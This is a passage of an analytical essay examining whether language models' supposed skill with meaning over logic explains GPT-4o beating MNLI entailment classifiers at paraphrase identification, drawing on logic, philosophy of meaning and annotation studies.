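# Does skill with meaning rather than logic explain why language models judge paraphrases better than entailment classifiers?

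## The study that made the claim and the argument it implies

Paraphrase identification is the task of deciding whether two texts express the same meaning in different words. In *Surprisal Minimisation over Goal-directed Alternatives Predicts Production Choice in Dialogue*, Utting, Giulianelli and Sinclair (2026) needed to do this for thousands of sentences and tried two kinds of program. A classifier trained to detect entailment, the relation in which the truth of one sentence guarantees the truth of another, agreed with human annotation on 85% of items. GPT-4o, a general-purpose language model, agreed on 98%. The researchers attributed the gap partly to language models in general being more capable with meaning than with logic, but they did not test that explanation.

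### Language models, LLM judges and entailment classifiers

A language model is a neural network that learns from large amounts of text to predict missing or upcoming words. GPT-4o predicts upcoming words, and it writes by repeatedly making a prediction and adding the result to the text. Further training makes such a model follow instructions, after which a user can give it a new task with a description in words, called a prompt.

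A large language model (LLM) judge is a general-purpose language model prompted to give a verdict on a text or a pair of texts. Zheng, Chiang and colleagues (2023) made an early systematic study of the practice in *Judging LLM-as-a-Judge with MT-Bench and Chatbot Arena*. They had GPT-4 choose the better of two chatbot answers, and its choices agreed with human ones more than 80% of the time, about as often as humans agreed with each other. But when they swapped the order of two very similar answers, GPT-4 gave a consistent verdict in only 65% of cases. On ten maths questions, each judged in both orders, it accepted a wrong answer as correct in 14 of 20 trials, and it could go wrong even on an elementary problem that it solved when asked separately. With a reference solution in the prompt, the failures fell to 3 of 20. A judge's accuracy therefore depends on the prompt as well as on the model's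 underlying ability.

An entailment classifier has the narrower task of assigning one of three labels to a pair of sentences, the premise and the hypothesis. The pairs below come from MNLI (Multi-Genre Natural Language Inference), a collection of 433,000 labelled pairs. Williams, Nangia and Bowman (2017) assembled it with paid annotators and described it in *A Broad-Coverage Challenge Corpus for Sentence Understanding through Inference*. Both classifiers in the dialogue study were trained on MNLI.

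| Label | Premise | Hypothesis |
|---|---|---|
| Entailment | At 8:34, the Boston Center controller received a third transmission from American 11 | The Boston Center controller got a third transmission from American 11. |
| Neutral | I am a lacto-vegetarian. | I enjoy eating cheese too much to abstain from dairy. |
| Contradiction | Met my first girlfriend that way. | I didn't meet my first girlfriend until later. |

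Roughly, given the premise, the hypothesis must be true (entailment), may be true (neutral) or must be false (contradiction). People do not always agree on the label. One of the annotators who rechecked the vegetarian pair chose entailment, and one who rechecked the girlfriend pair chose neutral.

Engineers usually build such a classifier in two stages, called pretraining and fine-tuning. RoBERTa-large, the base of one of the study's two classifiers, is a typical example. Liu, Ott and colleagues (2019), in *RoBERTa*, first pretrained a network with 355 million parameters (its adjustable numbers) on 160 gigabytes of text. They selected 15% of the words and word-pieces, hid most of those, and trained the network to restore the originals. They then fine-tuned it by training it further on labelled examples of one task. The version fine-tuned on MNLI chose the right label for 90.2% of held-out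 pairs.

The other classifier started from FLAN-T5-base, which has 250 million parameters according to the catalogue *Transformer models* (2023). The makers of FLAN-T5-base had already tuned it to follow instructions on a collection of 1,836 tasks. Utting and colleagues do not name the fine-tuned version they used. On the model-sharing site Hugging Face, the user sjrhuschlee reports an MNLI accuracy of about 87.5% for one public version, *flan-t5-base-mnli*.

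The comparison is between a large general-purpose model that takes instructions and two much smaller models fine-tuned for a single labelling task. "Language models against classifiers" is shorthand for this, since both classifiers are language models too.

### How the study sorted paraphrases

Paraphrase identification was a means to another end. Utting and colleagues, whose paper appeared at the July 2026 meeting of the Association for Computational Linguistics, wanted to know why speakers choose one wording over another. Their main candidate was surprisal, the negative logarithm of the probability that a language model gives to a stretch of text. Perhaps speakers favour the wording with the lowest surprisal among those that would serve the same purpose. To find out, the authors needed, for each thing a person had said, a set of things the person could have said to the same effect. Continuations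 with a different purpose would have muddied the comparison, so the filter that kept them out mattered to the main result. (In the end 53.4% of the human wordings had the lowest surprisal in their set, against 16.5% expected by chance.)

The human sentences came from Switchboard, a corpus of telephone conversations recorded around 1990. The authors cleaned the transcripts, kept 1,342 statements and questions of 10 to 30 words, and cut each one just after its main verb. In their example, "My boss confirmed" is the fixed opening, and the speaker chose the wording of the continuation, "that we were absolutely crazy."

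GPT-4o then generated 40 alternatives for each opening. Ten were paraphrases of the whole sentence that kept the opening words. The other thirty were free completions, for which GPT-4o received the opening but not the speaker's own ending. Ten of these were generated with no earlier conversation, ten with the previous utterance, and ten with as much of the earlier conversation as would fit. The authors dropped cases where GPT-4o refused to paraphrase or stopped short of ten, which left 309 openings and 12,360 generated continuations.

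The filter ran over all of them. It discarded any supposed paraphrase that failed and added to the paraphrase set any free completion that happened to match the speaker's meaning.

Utting and colleagues based the first version of their filter on a method from *Detecting hallucinations in large language models using semantic entropy* (Farquhar, Kossen and colleagues, 2024), which groups a model's repeated answers to a question by meaning. Two answers go into the same group only if each entails the other in the context of the question. Utting and colleagues ran their two MNLI classifiers on the dialogue data, counting "entailment" as a paraphrase and both "neutral" and "contradiction" as not a paraphrase. After checking 400 generations by hand, they abandoned this approach because they found the neutral label too ambiguous and the error rate too high.

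The dialogue study replaced the entailment classifier with GPT-4o as an LLM judge. The prompt contained two sentences, without the surrounding conversation, and instructions to answer "yes" if they were paraphrases and "no" if they were not. Farquhar and colleagues had also come to prefer a prompted language model, GPT-3.5, to a classifier trained on MNLI, but they still asked it about entailment, whereas the dialogue study changed both the model and the question.

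A lack of telephone talk in the training data seems unlikely to explain the classifiers' trouble. About a fifth of MNLI's training pairs (83,348 of 392,702) have a premise taken from Switchboard's telephone conversations.

The prompts show what counted as a paraphrase in the study more clearly than any definition in the paper. Each prompt included one worked example. The example for writing paraphrases gave ten acceptable answers for "The cat jumped over the dog", including "The cat jumped over the dog without making a sound". In others, the cat barely misses the dog, or the dog is dozing, or the dog is a husky. All ten add information that the original doesn't give, even though the instruction asked GPT-4o to keep the sentence "factually the same". The example for judging paraphrases paired "The cat jumped over the dog" with "The cat jumped over a dog" and gave yes as the correct answer,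 with no example of a pair that should get a no.

Most people would accept "a dog" in conversation. The silent cat is harder to accept, because a listener learns something new from the longer sentence. But the authors wanted wordings that serve the same communicative goal, so they allowed considerable changes in meaning. Their alternatives for the boss sentence include "that our behaviour was seriously flawed", which differs quite a bit from "absolutely crazy".

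### How much the accuracy figures can bear

The main text reports that GPT-4o got 98.75% of 400 sampled judgements right, or 395, while the appendix gives 98% against 85% on "a manually-annotated sample of 400 items". Since 98.75 would round up to 99, either the authors dropped the decimals or the two figures come from separate counts. The appendix also attributes the 98% to "GPT-4" a few lines before it names GPT-4o, which is probably a slip.

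A sample of 400 leaves some room for luck. The usual way to express this is a 95% interval, a range built so that, over many repeated samples, about 95% of such ranges would contain the true accuracy. With p for the observed share correct, n for the number of items and z = 1.96, the Wilson method gives the limits as

(p + z²/2n ± z√(p(1 − p)/n + z²/4n²)) / (1 + z²/n)

| System | Reported accuracy | Correct out of 400 | 95% interval |
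|---|---|---|---|
| Entailment classifier (appendix) | 85% | 340 | 81.2% to 88.2% |
| GPT-4o (appendix) | 98% | 392 | 96.1% to 99.0% |
| GPT-4o (main text) | 98.75% | 395 | 97.1% to 99.5% |

The classifier's interval lies well below both of GPT-4o's. The appendix figures differ by 13 points, with a 95% interval from about 9 to 17 if they are treated as two independent samples. The formula also assumes that the items are independent, but some of the 400 may share the same human sentence, so the intervals should probably be a little wider. That would not be enough to close the gap, so chance in which items were sampled is a poor explanation for it.

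It is harder to tell what the 85% measures. Utting and colleagues tested two classifiers but report one figure, without saying whether it belongs to one of them or combines both. They also don't give the direction of the entailment test. "The cat jumped over the dog without making a sound" entails the shorter sentence but is not entailed by it, and the same is true of all ten worked paraphrases. A classifier that never made a mistake about entailment would accept all ten with the longer sentence as premise. It would accept none with the shorter one as premise, or under the two-way test that Farquhar and colleagues used. Its score on those examples could therefore be 100% or zero, depending on which test was used. Utting and colleagues also don't report how many of the real paraphrases added information in the same way.

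The paper also omits the share of true paraphrases among the 400, and an accuracy figure means little without it. GPT-4o wrote 3,090 of the 12,360 continuations, exactly a quarter, as paraphrases. If the 400 were a random sample of the whole pool, roughly 100 would be intended paraphrases, and a program that always answered "no" would score about 75%, only about ten points below the classifier's 85%. A classifier could wrongly reject 60 of those 100 and still score 85% if it got everything else right. If the sample instead came mostly from the intended paraphrases, the baseline would be a program that always answered "yes", and GPT-4o's 98% would look less impressive. Separate error rates for paraphrases and non-paraphrases would settle the matter, but the paper gives only the overall accuracy.

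It is also unclear whether both systems were tested on the same items. The appendix's wording suggests a single sample. If so, the evidence for a real difference is very strong, because GPT-4o must have been right on at least 52 items that the classifier got wrong. If there were two samples, one may have contained more easy pairs than the other. There were many easy pairs, since most free completions presumably differed clearly in meaning from the sentence they were compared with. In the paper's example, the boss confirms that the meeting has been rescheduled, which hardly any method would confuse with a remark about being crazy.

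Finally, the authors do not say how many people did the annotation, or whether they had seen the model's verdict before giving their own. Someone who checks an existing "yes" may be more lenient than someone who labels the pair without seeing a verdict. These problems don't cast doubt on the result for practical purposes, because the authors needed a filter that agreed with their own idea of a paraphrase, and GPT-4o supplied one. But the figures are weak evidence about why GPT-4o did better.

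### The explanation as an argument

In one sentence of the appendix, Utting and colleagues give three reasons for preferring GPT-4o to the entailment classifiers. The first is that deciding whether two sentences are paraphrases is a well-defined and simpler task, especially with sentences this short. The second is that the task exploits "LMs greater level of capability for semantic meaning over logical equivalency". They support this by citing GSM-Symbolic, a benchmark on which language models lose accuracy when a maths problem's names, numbers or clauses change. The third is that GPT-4o is far larger and more powerful than the classifiers.

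The sentence justifies a choice of tool, and the paper's conclusions about speakers do not rest on it. The authors would have been entitled to use GPT-4o with no explanation at all, on the strength of the hand check. But the second reason is a substantive claim about language models, and a reader could easily carry it away as a finding. Spelled out, it has three premises:

1. The performance premise: LLM judges identify paraphrases more accurately than entailment classifiers do.
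2. The strength premise: language models are better at semantic equivalence than at logical equivalence.
3. The explanatory premise: the difference named in the strength premise causes the advantage named in the performance premise.

Two statements are semantically equivalent, as the term is used here, if ordinary readers judge that they mean the same thing. Logical equivalence is stricter and requires that the statements' logical form alone give them the same truth value in every possible interpretation.

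The first two premises could both be true and the third still false. The performance premise compares two kinds of system on one task, while the strength premise compares one kind of system with itself on two tasks. A pianist who plays Chopin better than Bach may still play Chopin worse than other pianists do. Explaining the 13-point gap by the strength premise requires a further claim about the classifiers, for instance that they were testing for logical equivalence or that they lack GPT-4o's feel for meaning. Neither claim is obvious, because MNLI's annotators were ordinary readers writing ordinary sentences, and because RoBERTa and FLAN-T5 are themselves language models and would have any strength that all language models share.

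A more modest reading of the remark fits the sentence at least as well. Perhaps Utting and colleagues were explaining why they asked GPT-4o about paraphrase instead of entailment. On that reading, the strength premise concerns only GPT-4o and implies that it should sort the same 400 items more accurately when asked whether two sentences are paraphrases than when asked whether each entails the other. Utting and colleagues don't report running GPT-4o with the entailment question.

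## Paraphrase, semantic equivalence and logical equivalence

Utting and colleagues contrast "semantic meaning" with "logical equivalency" but define neither, and other writers make little or no distinction between the two. In logic, semantics is the study of what makes formulas true, so logicians usually use "semantically equivalent" to mean logically equivalent. Bhagat and Hovy (2013), in *What Is a Paraphrase?*, come close to this usage when they write that the logical definition of paraphrase requires "strict semantic equivalence". *Do LLMs Really Struggle at NL-FOL Translation?* (2025), a study of translation from English into logic, includes a prompt for a verdict on "semantic/ logic equivalence (meaning preservation)", which appears to treat these terms as interchangeable. If semantic and logical equivalence were the same, the strength premise would compare an ability with itself, so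 the premise needs the reader-based sense of semantic equivalence.

### Logical and necessary equivalence

Logical equivalence is a relation between formulas. An interpretation gives a meaning to every part of a formula except the logical words, such as "not", "and", "or" and "if". In the simplest case the parts are whole statements, p and q, and an interpretation just makes each of them true or false. With I ⊨ A short for "A is true in interpretation I", the definition is:

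A and B are logically equivalent if and only if, for every interpretation I, I ⊨ A exactly when I ⊨ B.

Two statements allow four interpretations, so a small table can list them all. The symbol ¬ stands for "not", ∧ for "and", and ∨ for "or" (including the case where both parts are true). The arrow → stands for "if … then", which counts as false only when its first part is true and its second part is false.

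| p | q | p → q | ¬q → ¬p | ¬(p ∧ q) | ¬p ∨ ¬q |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| true | true | true | true | false | false |
| true | false | false | false | true | true |
| false | true | true | true | true | true |
| false | false | true | true | true | true |

The columns for p → q and ¬q → ¬p match in every row, so a conditional is logically equivalent to its contrapositive, which swaps the two parts and negates both. The last two columns also match, which is one of De Morgan's laws, that "not (p and q)" is equivalent to "(not p) or (not q)".

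A truth table can be applied to English sentences only after someone translates them into formulas, and people can dispute the translation. Translating "if" as the logical arrow (→) is notoriously disputed. An arrow formula is true whenever its first part is false, so this translation would make "If Clinton is Australian, then Mars is made of marbles" true. The example comes from *Hyperintensionality* (2021), a Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry on differences of meaning between sentences that can't differ in truth value.

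Interpretations also don't have to preserve the meanings of ordinary words. "Vera is a vixen" and "Vera is a female fox" are not logically equivalent, because an interpretation can make "vixen" apply to teapots. Necessary equivalence keeps the meanings of the words fixed. Two sentences are necessarily equivalent if they are true in exactly the same possible worlds, where a possible world is a way things could have been. The two sentences about Vera are necessarily equivalent, and so are "You have 40% chances of succeeding" and "You have 60% chances of failing", another example from the encyclopedia. Logically equivalent sentences are always necessarily equivalent, but the sentences about Vera show that the reverse does not hold.

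### Why equivalent sentences can differ in meaning

"2 + 2 = 4" and "Equilateral triangles are equiangular" are necessarily equivalent because both are true in every possible world. But neither is a paraphrase of the other, since one is about addition and the other is about triangles. Sentences that might have been false can also be necessarily equivalent without being paraphrases. "Snow is white" is true in the same worlds as "The proposition that snow is white is true", but only the longer sentence is about a proposition.

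Philosophers call a notion hyperintensional if it can distinguish between necessarily equivalent sentences in this way. Belief appears to be hyperintensional, since people are more likely to expect a good outcome after hearing about a 40% chance of success than after hearing about a 60% chance of failure. Synonymy, or sameness of meaning, also appears to be hyperintensional, so it is stricter than necessary equivalence. Logical equivalence doesn't guarantee synonymy either, and Vera's two sentences are synonymous without being logically equivalent.

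How strict synonymy should be is an open question, but not every change of wording changes the meaning. "It's windy and rainy today" surely means the same with the adjectives swapped. One family of theories described in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry represents a sentence's content as a pair ⟨W, T⟩, where W is the set of worlds in which the sentence is true and T is its topic. Two sentences have the same content only if they match on both. A truth of arithmetic and a truth about triangles therefore differ in content, though both are true in every world. But on this account "not", "and" and "or" add nothing to a topic, so the two sides of a De Morgan law share both worlds and topic, and have the same content. If readers dislike a De Morgan rewording, the reason on such a theory must lie outside content, perhaps in the effort of untangling the negations.

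The philosopher Timothy Williamson thinks that the search for differences in meaning between sentences true in the same worlds rests on bad evidence. People accept "Vera is a vixen because Vera is a female fox" but resist the reverse, although "vixen" and "female fox" are synonyms. He argues that intuition is therefore a poor guide in other cases too, and that the differences people feel come from unreliable mental shortcuts. *Saying the Same Thing* (2026) replies that it is easy to produce endless examples of sentences that are true in the same worlds but say different things, which is a problem for any attempt to explain them all this way.

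This dispute is about what meaning is. Both sides accept that readers react differently to some necessarily equivalent sentences, and semantic equivalence, as used here, depends only on readers' judgments.

### Eight pairs that separate the notions

A paraphrase is a rewording that ordinary readers accept as saying the same thing in its context. That context can matter a lot. In an example used to train annotators for *What's Mine becomes Yours* (2024), a study of news interviews, a guest talks about sending someone "here to me" and the host replies with "New Jersey" and the guest's name. The annotators learned to treat these as the same content, even though "here" and "New Jersey" are far from synonymous out of context.

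The pairs below cover every combination of logical equivalence and acceptance as a paraphrase.

| Text A | Text B | Logically equivalent | Necessarily equivalent | Accepted as a paraphrase |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| It's windy and rainy today. | It's rainy and windy today. | yes | yes | yes |
| If it rains, the match will be off. | If the match isn't off, it won't rain. | yes, reading "if" as → | yes, on the same reading | no |
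| Tom didn't eat both the pie and the cake. | Tom didn't eat the pie or he didn't eat the cake. | yes | yes | probably not |
| Rome is in Italy or it isn't. | 44 is the sum of two primes or it isn't. | yes | yes | no |
| Vera is a vixen. | Vera is a female fox. | no | yes | yes |
| A federal magistrate in Fort Lauderdale ordered him held without bail. | He was ordered held without bail Wednesday by a federal judge … | no | no | yes |
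| The flight goes from New York to Florida. | The flight goes from Florida to New York. | no | no | no |
| Only the nurse checked the charts. | The nurse checked only the charts. | no | no | no |

The magistrate pair is from a corpus of news sentences, where it is labelled "paraphrase". *A Qualitative Evaluation Framework for Paraphrase Identification* (Kovatchev, Martí and colleagues, 2019) used that corpus to test paraphrase systems. The flight pair is adapted from an example in *PAWS* (Zhang, Baldridge and He, 2019), a collection of 108,463 pairs with high word overlap that human raters sorted into paraphrases and non-paraphrases. The other verdicts in the last column are guesses at what most readers would say.

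Some of these guesses are firmer than others. The contrapositive about the match sounds wrong because it seems to make the weather depend on the match. "Tom didn't eat the pie or he didn't eat the cake" sounds like a remark by someone who doesn't know which one he left. A patient reader might come to accept either pair, but would never take a remark about Rome to mean the same as a remark about 44.

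### Paraphrase as two-way entailment

Researchers usually try to make paraphrase precise by equating it with two-way entailment, as Farquhar and colleagues did when they grouped a model's answers by meaning. Androutsopoulos and Malakasiotis (2009) describe this approach in *A Survey of Paraphrasing and Textual Entailment Methods*. If a reader who trusts either text can infer the other, then neither contains information the other lacks. This definition replaces a vague question about sameness with two more precise questions about inference, and it lets researchers borrow methods from logic.

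In symbols, let φ₁ and φ₂ be formulas that represent the meanings of two texts, and let B be a body of background knowledge that all speakers share. The texts are paraphrases if and only if

(φ₁ ∧ B) ⊨ φ₂ and (φ₂ ∧ B) ⊨ φ₁

where ⊨ between formulas means that every interpretation that makes the left side true also makes the right side true. Suppose that B contains one rule, that whoever paints something is the author of that work. Then "Leonardo da Vinci painted the Mona Lisa" entails "Mona Lisa is the work of Leonardo da Vinci". The reverse fails, because a work could also be a symphony. To make the two sentences paraphrases, B would need a rule that runs the other way as well.

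How strict the test is depends on what B contains. If B is empty, two-way entailment is logical equivalence. If B contains all the facts about word meaning and nothing else, the test comes close to necessary equivalence. Once B includes facts about the world, pairs that are not equivalent in either sense can pass. Androutsopoulos and Malakasiotis concede that it may be unclear whether a given piece of knowledge belongs in B.

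This problem is common in practice. Bhagat and Hovy count "The government declared victory in Iraq" and "Bush declared victory in Iraq" as paraphrases, which requires B to include the name of the president. They classified the differences in wording in 30 sentence pairs from each of two corpora. External knowledge of this sort accounted for 32% of the differences in the news corpus, but only 6% in a corpus of alternative translations.

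### Everyday paraphrases are approximate

Even proponents of the two-way definition apply it loosely. Androutsopoulos and Malakasiotis note that "Wonderworks Ltd. is the constructor of the new bridge" does not imply that the bridge is finished, whereas "Wonderworks Ltd. constructed the new bridge" does. Most people would still accept the two sentences as paraphrases, so their survey describes paraphrases as conveying "almost" the same information.

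Bhagat and Hovy use the term quasi-paraphrase for texts that convey approximately the same meaning in different words. They disregard differences of attitude, connotation and modality (whether something is so, must be so or might be so). For example, they count the statement that a bus seats 40 students and the statement that the school can "cram" 40 into it as quasi-paraphrases. They list 25 operations that produce quasi-paraphrases, made ten examples for nearly every operation, and had two annotators accept or reject each example.

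| Operation | Example | Acceptance |
|---|---|---|
| Repetition or ellipsis | "Chris can run fast, too" becomes "Chris can, too" | 100% |
| Approximate numbers | "32 miles from here" becomes "around 30 minutes from here" | 95% |
| Change of voice | "Pat loves Chris" becomes "Chris is loved by Pat" | 85% |
| Change of modality | "Google must buy YouTube" becomes "Google bought YouTube" | 80% |
| Change of tense | "Pat loved Chris" becomes "Pat loves Chris" | 70% |
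| Semantic implication | "fighting the terrorists" becomes "eliminating the terrorists" | 70% |
| Device for its operator | "The pilot took off" becomes "The plane took off" | 30% |

Each percentage rests on 20 judgements, so the gap between 85% and 95% is only two judgements, and the exact ranking means little. The examples in the table illustrate the operations and may not be the ones the annotators saw. Even so, changes of tense and modality usually break entailment in at least one direction, and the annotators still accepted most of them.

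Pavlick, Bos and colleagues write in *Adding Semantics to Data-Driven Paraphrasing* that the two-way definition "is wrong". They point to the Paraphrase Database, a huge collection of phrase pairs that a program extracted by finding English phrases with the same foreign translation. It contains one-way pairs such as "little girl" and "girl", and even opposites such as "nobody" and "someone". The opposites are weak evidence, since they show only that the extraction made mistakes. The one-way pairs are stronger evidence, because replacing "little girl" with "girl" often does no harm.

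### How often human labels coincide

Gold, Kovatchev and Zesch (2019) tested the two-way definition directly in *Annotating and analyzing the interactions between meaning relations*. They wrote 13 sentences about education, technology and language, and asked 15 people to write other sentences that would be true, or false, given each one. They then made 520 pairs from the results, and ten crowdworkers judged each pair for each relation. For paraphrase, the workers judged whether the two sentences had approximately the same meaning. For entailment, they judged whether one sentence made the other true, in each direction. The researchers collected the judgements on each relation separately so that one answer would not influence another, and gave a pair a label if at least 60% of the workers chose it.

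The published percentages and totals imply the following counts.

| | Two-way entailment | One-way entailment | No entailment | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Paraphrase | 102 | 45 | 13 | 160 |
| Not a paraphrase | 7 | 41 | 312 | 360 |

Two-way entailment was almost enough for paraphrase, since 94% of the pairs that had it were paraphrases. But it was far from necessary, because only 64% of the paraphrases had it. Another 28% had entailment in one direction only, and 8% had it in neither.

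One of the 13 pairs with no entailment matches "Girls get a good school education everywhere" with a sentence that gives girls around the world a higher chance of such an education. A higher chance of something is no guarantee of it, and getting something doesn't show that the chance was higher, but 80% of the workers accepted the pair as a paraphrase. Among the seven exceptions of the opposite kind is "Reading the Bible requires studying Latin" with "The Bible is written in Latin". The workers found that each made the other true, yet did not find the same content in them. (Strictly, neither follows from the other, because translations exist. The workers were reading "makes true" generously.)

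By these counts, a program that perfectly reproduced the workers' entailment labels, and answered "paraphrase" only when entailment ran in both directions, would agree with their paraphrase labels on 455 of the 520 pairs (87.5%). It would miss 58 paraphrases and wrongly accept seven pairs. If it accepted entailment in either direction, it would score only slightly higher, at 88.3%, but most of its errors would be wrong acceptances, with 48 of those and 13 missed paraphrases.

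The entailment classifier in the dialogue study scored 85%. The two figures may be close by coincidence, since the two sets of sentences are very different. Still, a perfect judge of entailment could score around the mid-80s if its answers were marked against people's judgments of paraphrase.

The study of the 520 pairs may overstate the mismatch. The workers' guidelines were loose, and Gold and colleagues stress that their findings depend heavily on those guidelines. Labeling a pair as entailment in both directions also required two separate majorities, and individual workers agreed with the majority only 83% of the time, so some of the 58 misses are probably noise. Finally, nobody wrote these sentences as rewordings of one another, and a person deliberately rewording a text would presumably stay closer to it.

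### What typologies of paraphrase can decide

If paraphrase has no simple definition, a list of permitted changes, such as Bhagat and Hovy's 25 operations, might serve instead. The magistrate pair comes from a corpus of 5,801 pairs of news texts with labels for 27 kinds of change, including spelling, word order, negation and the addition or deletion of material. *Decomposing and Comparing Meaning Relations*, a later paper by Kovatchev, Gold and colleagues, uses 26 linguistic categories and eight based on reasoning, and applies them to entailment and contradiction as well as paraphrase.

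These lists describe differences well, but they can't be used to decide whether two sentences mean the same thing. In the news corpus, the kinds of change were about as common among non-paraphrases as among paraphrases. One sentence in the magistrate pair adds "Wednesday", and the pair is still a paraphrase. Another pair, in which Microsoft shares fell 5% to $27.45 in one sentence and 4.7% to $27.54 in the other, is labelled "not a paraphrase". Yet Bhagat and Hovy's annotators nearly always accepted approximate numbers. Exact figures matter more in a report on share prices than in directions to Disneyland.

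Small differences between paraphrases can also add up. Logical equivalence is transitive, meaning that if A is equivalent to B and B to C, then A is equivalent to C. Berto and Hornischer (2023), in *Cognitive synonymy*, argue that sameness of meaning for a thinker may not be transitive, so each sentence in a series could match the next while the first and last differ. For example, "The bus seats 40 students" could be reworded with "accommodates", then "fits", and finally as "The driver can cram 40 students into the bus". A reader might accept each step but still reject the last version as a paraphrase of the first.

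### Which verdicts count as errors

A grader who has to say whether a rewording preserves meaning can be right by one of these definitions and wrong by another.

| Pair | Logical equivalence | Strict two-way entailment | Paraphrase |
|---|---|---|---|
| Vixen and female fox | reject | accept | accept |
| Rome and 44 | accept | accept | reject |
| Magistrate and judge, with "Wednesday" added | reject | reject | accept |
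| Flight with the cities swapped | reject | reject | reject |
| Moved "only" | reject | reject | reject |

Accepting the swapped cities or the moved "only" is a mistake by every standard, so such pairs are the cleanest test of a grader. The Rome pair shows that the two-way test can be too lenient, but people seldom write tautologies, and only seven of the 520 pairs in the crowdworker study passed the two-way test without being paraphrases. Added and missing details are far more common. Pairs that differ in this way fail the two-way test, though ordinary readers often see no problem with them. Whether rejecting them is an error depends on the standard chosen, as with the extra details in the dialogue study's cat sentences.

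A grader can also avoid the forced choice. The *Annotation Guidelines for the Turku Paraphrase Corpus* (2021) have annotators add an arrow when one text is more general than the other, so that substitution works in only one direction. If each text has a detail that the other lacks, the pair gets a lower grade and no arrow. Users of the labels can then decide whether a lost detail matters for their purpose.

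## What an entailment classifier decides

The people who defined the entailment task, and those who wrote the training examples, relied on the judgement of ordinary readers. But the word "entailment" suggests logic, and many researchers describe entailment classifiers in logical terms. *Semantic Uncertainty* (Kuhn, Gal and Farquhar, 2023) explains "entail" as "logically imply", and the textbook *Dive into Deep Learning* (2021) describes the task as finding "the logical relationship" between two texts. Utting and colleagues similarly contrast meaning with "logical equivalency".

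### Entailment as readers judge it

Ido Dagan, Oren Glickman and Bernardo Magnini ran the first shared competition in recognising entailment. Their definition, published in the *Proceedings of the First Challenge Workshop Recognizing Textual Entailment* (2005) of PASCAL, a European research network, is that a text T entails a hypothesis H if people, reading both in the usual way, can infer the meaning of H from T. *The Seventh PASCAL Recognizing Textual Entailment Challenge* repeats a later wording from Dagan and colleagues: T entails H if a human reading T would typically infer that H is most likely true.

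Both wordings assume common background knowledge and don't require certainty. One text in the 2005 competition mentioned a shootout in May 1993 that killed a cardinal. The organisers counted it as entailing that he died in 1993, although in theory he could have been wounded in the shooting and died in 1994. They also ignored differences of tense. They said that working out how their notion related to logical entailment was beyond the competition's scope.

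*Defining Textual Entailment*, by Korman, Mack and colleagues, gives examples of textual entailment without logical implication, and of the reverse. "Most of the passengers in the crash last year survived" textually entails that some died, because a writer who knew that everyone survived would have said so. It doesn't logically imply that anyone died, since "most" is compatible with "all". Conversely, "Oswego is the capital of New York" logically implies that El Paso either is or isn't the capital of Texas, since every statement implies a tautology, but no reader would say that the second statement follows from the first.

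Korman and colleagues also think that "most likely true" is too weak. Someone who reads that John entered a million-ticket raffle would infer that he most probably lost, but the text doesn't entail that he lost. They propose that T entails H if a typical reader would be justified in inferring H itself from T. This definition is stricter, but it still makes entailment relative to a group of readers, since a chemist can infer things from a compound's name that other people can't.

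The MNLI instructions were similarly stricter than the 2005 definition. Williams and colleagues showed each worker a sentence and asked for three new ones, one definitely correct about the situation described, one possibly correct and one definitely incorrect. Workers were to use only the description and "what you know about the world", and received no rules of inference. *Stress-Testing the Reasoning Competence of LLMs With Proofs Under Minimal Formalism* (2026) calls this general approach "entailment by democracy". The paper accepts it as a way to study everyday inference, but notes that it provides no independent standard for whether an inference is correct.

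The workers often disagreed. Four more people labelled each development and test pair, and the majority label among all five became the official one. All five agreed on only 58.2% of pairs, and an individual's label matched the official one 88.7% of the time. RoBERTa-large, at 90.2%, therefore matches the official labels about as often as a typical annotator does. Each training pair has only the label that its writer was aiming for.

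### From two sentences to three probabilities

RoBERTa and DeBERTa, a later network of similar design, process a pair of sentences in four steps.

1. A program splits the sentences into words and word-pieces and joins them into one sequence, premise first. It adds a marker at the start and another between the two sentences.
2. The network turns each piece into a vector (a list of numbers) and passes the vectors through a stack of layers. Each layer updates every vector with a weighted mixture of the others, so the vector for a word in the hypothesis comes to reflect the words of the premise.
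3. A small final layer converts the vector at the start marker into three scores, one for each label.
4. A formula called softmax turns the scores into probabilities that add up to 1.

If the scores for entailment, neutral and contradiction are z₁, z₂ and z₃, the probability of label k is

pₖ = exp(zₖ) / (exp(z₁) + exp(z₂) + exp(z₃))

Scores of 2, 1 and −2, for example, give probabilities of 0.72, 0.27 and 0.01, and the classifier would label the pair "entailment". Fine-tuning on MNLI repeatedly adjusts the network's parameters to raise p, the probability of the label in the data, by lowering −ln p. A model like FLAN-T5 can also work this way, or it can write the label's name as text.

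None of these steps translates a sentence into a formula or looks for a proof. Any sensitivity to logical form has to be learned from patterns in the training text and labels, and it may be shallow. *LLM and Human Modes of Representation* (2026) reviews experiments on BERT, the network on which RoBERTa was modelled. Researchers fine-tuned BERT on corrupted, meaningless sentences and then tested it on meaningful ones. The results suggested that it relied mainly on surface patterns and statistical cues. If the classifiers in the dialogue study do the same, their errors are unlikely to come from relying too much on logic.

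### Three rules for sameness

A classifier's label applies in one direction only. Reversing the sentences makes a new input, which can get a different label. To decide whether two texts mean the same, researchers need a rule for turning labels into a yes or a no, and they have used three:

- **One-way entailment:** the texts match if A, as premise, entails B.
- **Two-way entailment:** they match only if A entails B and B entails A.
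- **The looser rule:** they match if there is entailment in at least one direction and contradiction in neither.

Two-way entailment has been part of the field from the start. The organisers of the PASCAL competition suggested that a correct translation and a reference translation should entail each other. *Measuring Free-Form Decision-Making Inconsistency of Language Models in Military Crisis Simulations* (Shrivastava, Hullman and Lamparth, 2024) describes the looser rule and credits it to Farquhar and colleagues.

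The rules give different results when one text adds a detail. Farquhar and colleagues asked a language model when the broadcaster BSkyB launched its digital service. It sometimes answered 1998 and sometimes 1 October 1998. The table shows this pair in both orders, then two invented pairs, with the labels a careful reader would give.

| Text A | Text B | A to B | B to A | One-way | Two-way | Looser |
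|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| It was launched on 1 October 1998. | It was launched in 1998. | entailment | neutral | same | different | same |
| It was launched in 1998. | It was launched on 1 October 1998. | neutral | entailment | different | different | same |
| It was launched on 1 October 1998. | It was launched in 1998 after months of testing. | neutral | neutral | different | different | different |
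| It was launched on 1 October 1998. | It was launched on 3 March 1998. | contradiction | contradiction | different | different | different |

The one-way rule accepts the BSkyB answers in only one order, and the two-way rule rejects them in both. Farquhar and colleagues count the two-way rule's rejection as a failure of their own method, because the exact day was probably irrelevant to the question. The looser rule accepts the answers in either order but still rejects the third pair, where each text has a detail that the other lacks. No rule based on these labels alone can distinguish that pair from two remarks on different subjects, which are also labelled neutral.

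### Grouping answers by meaning

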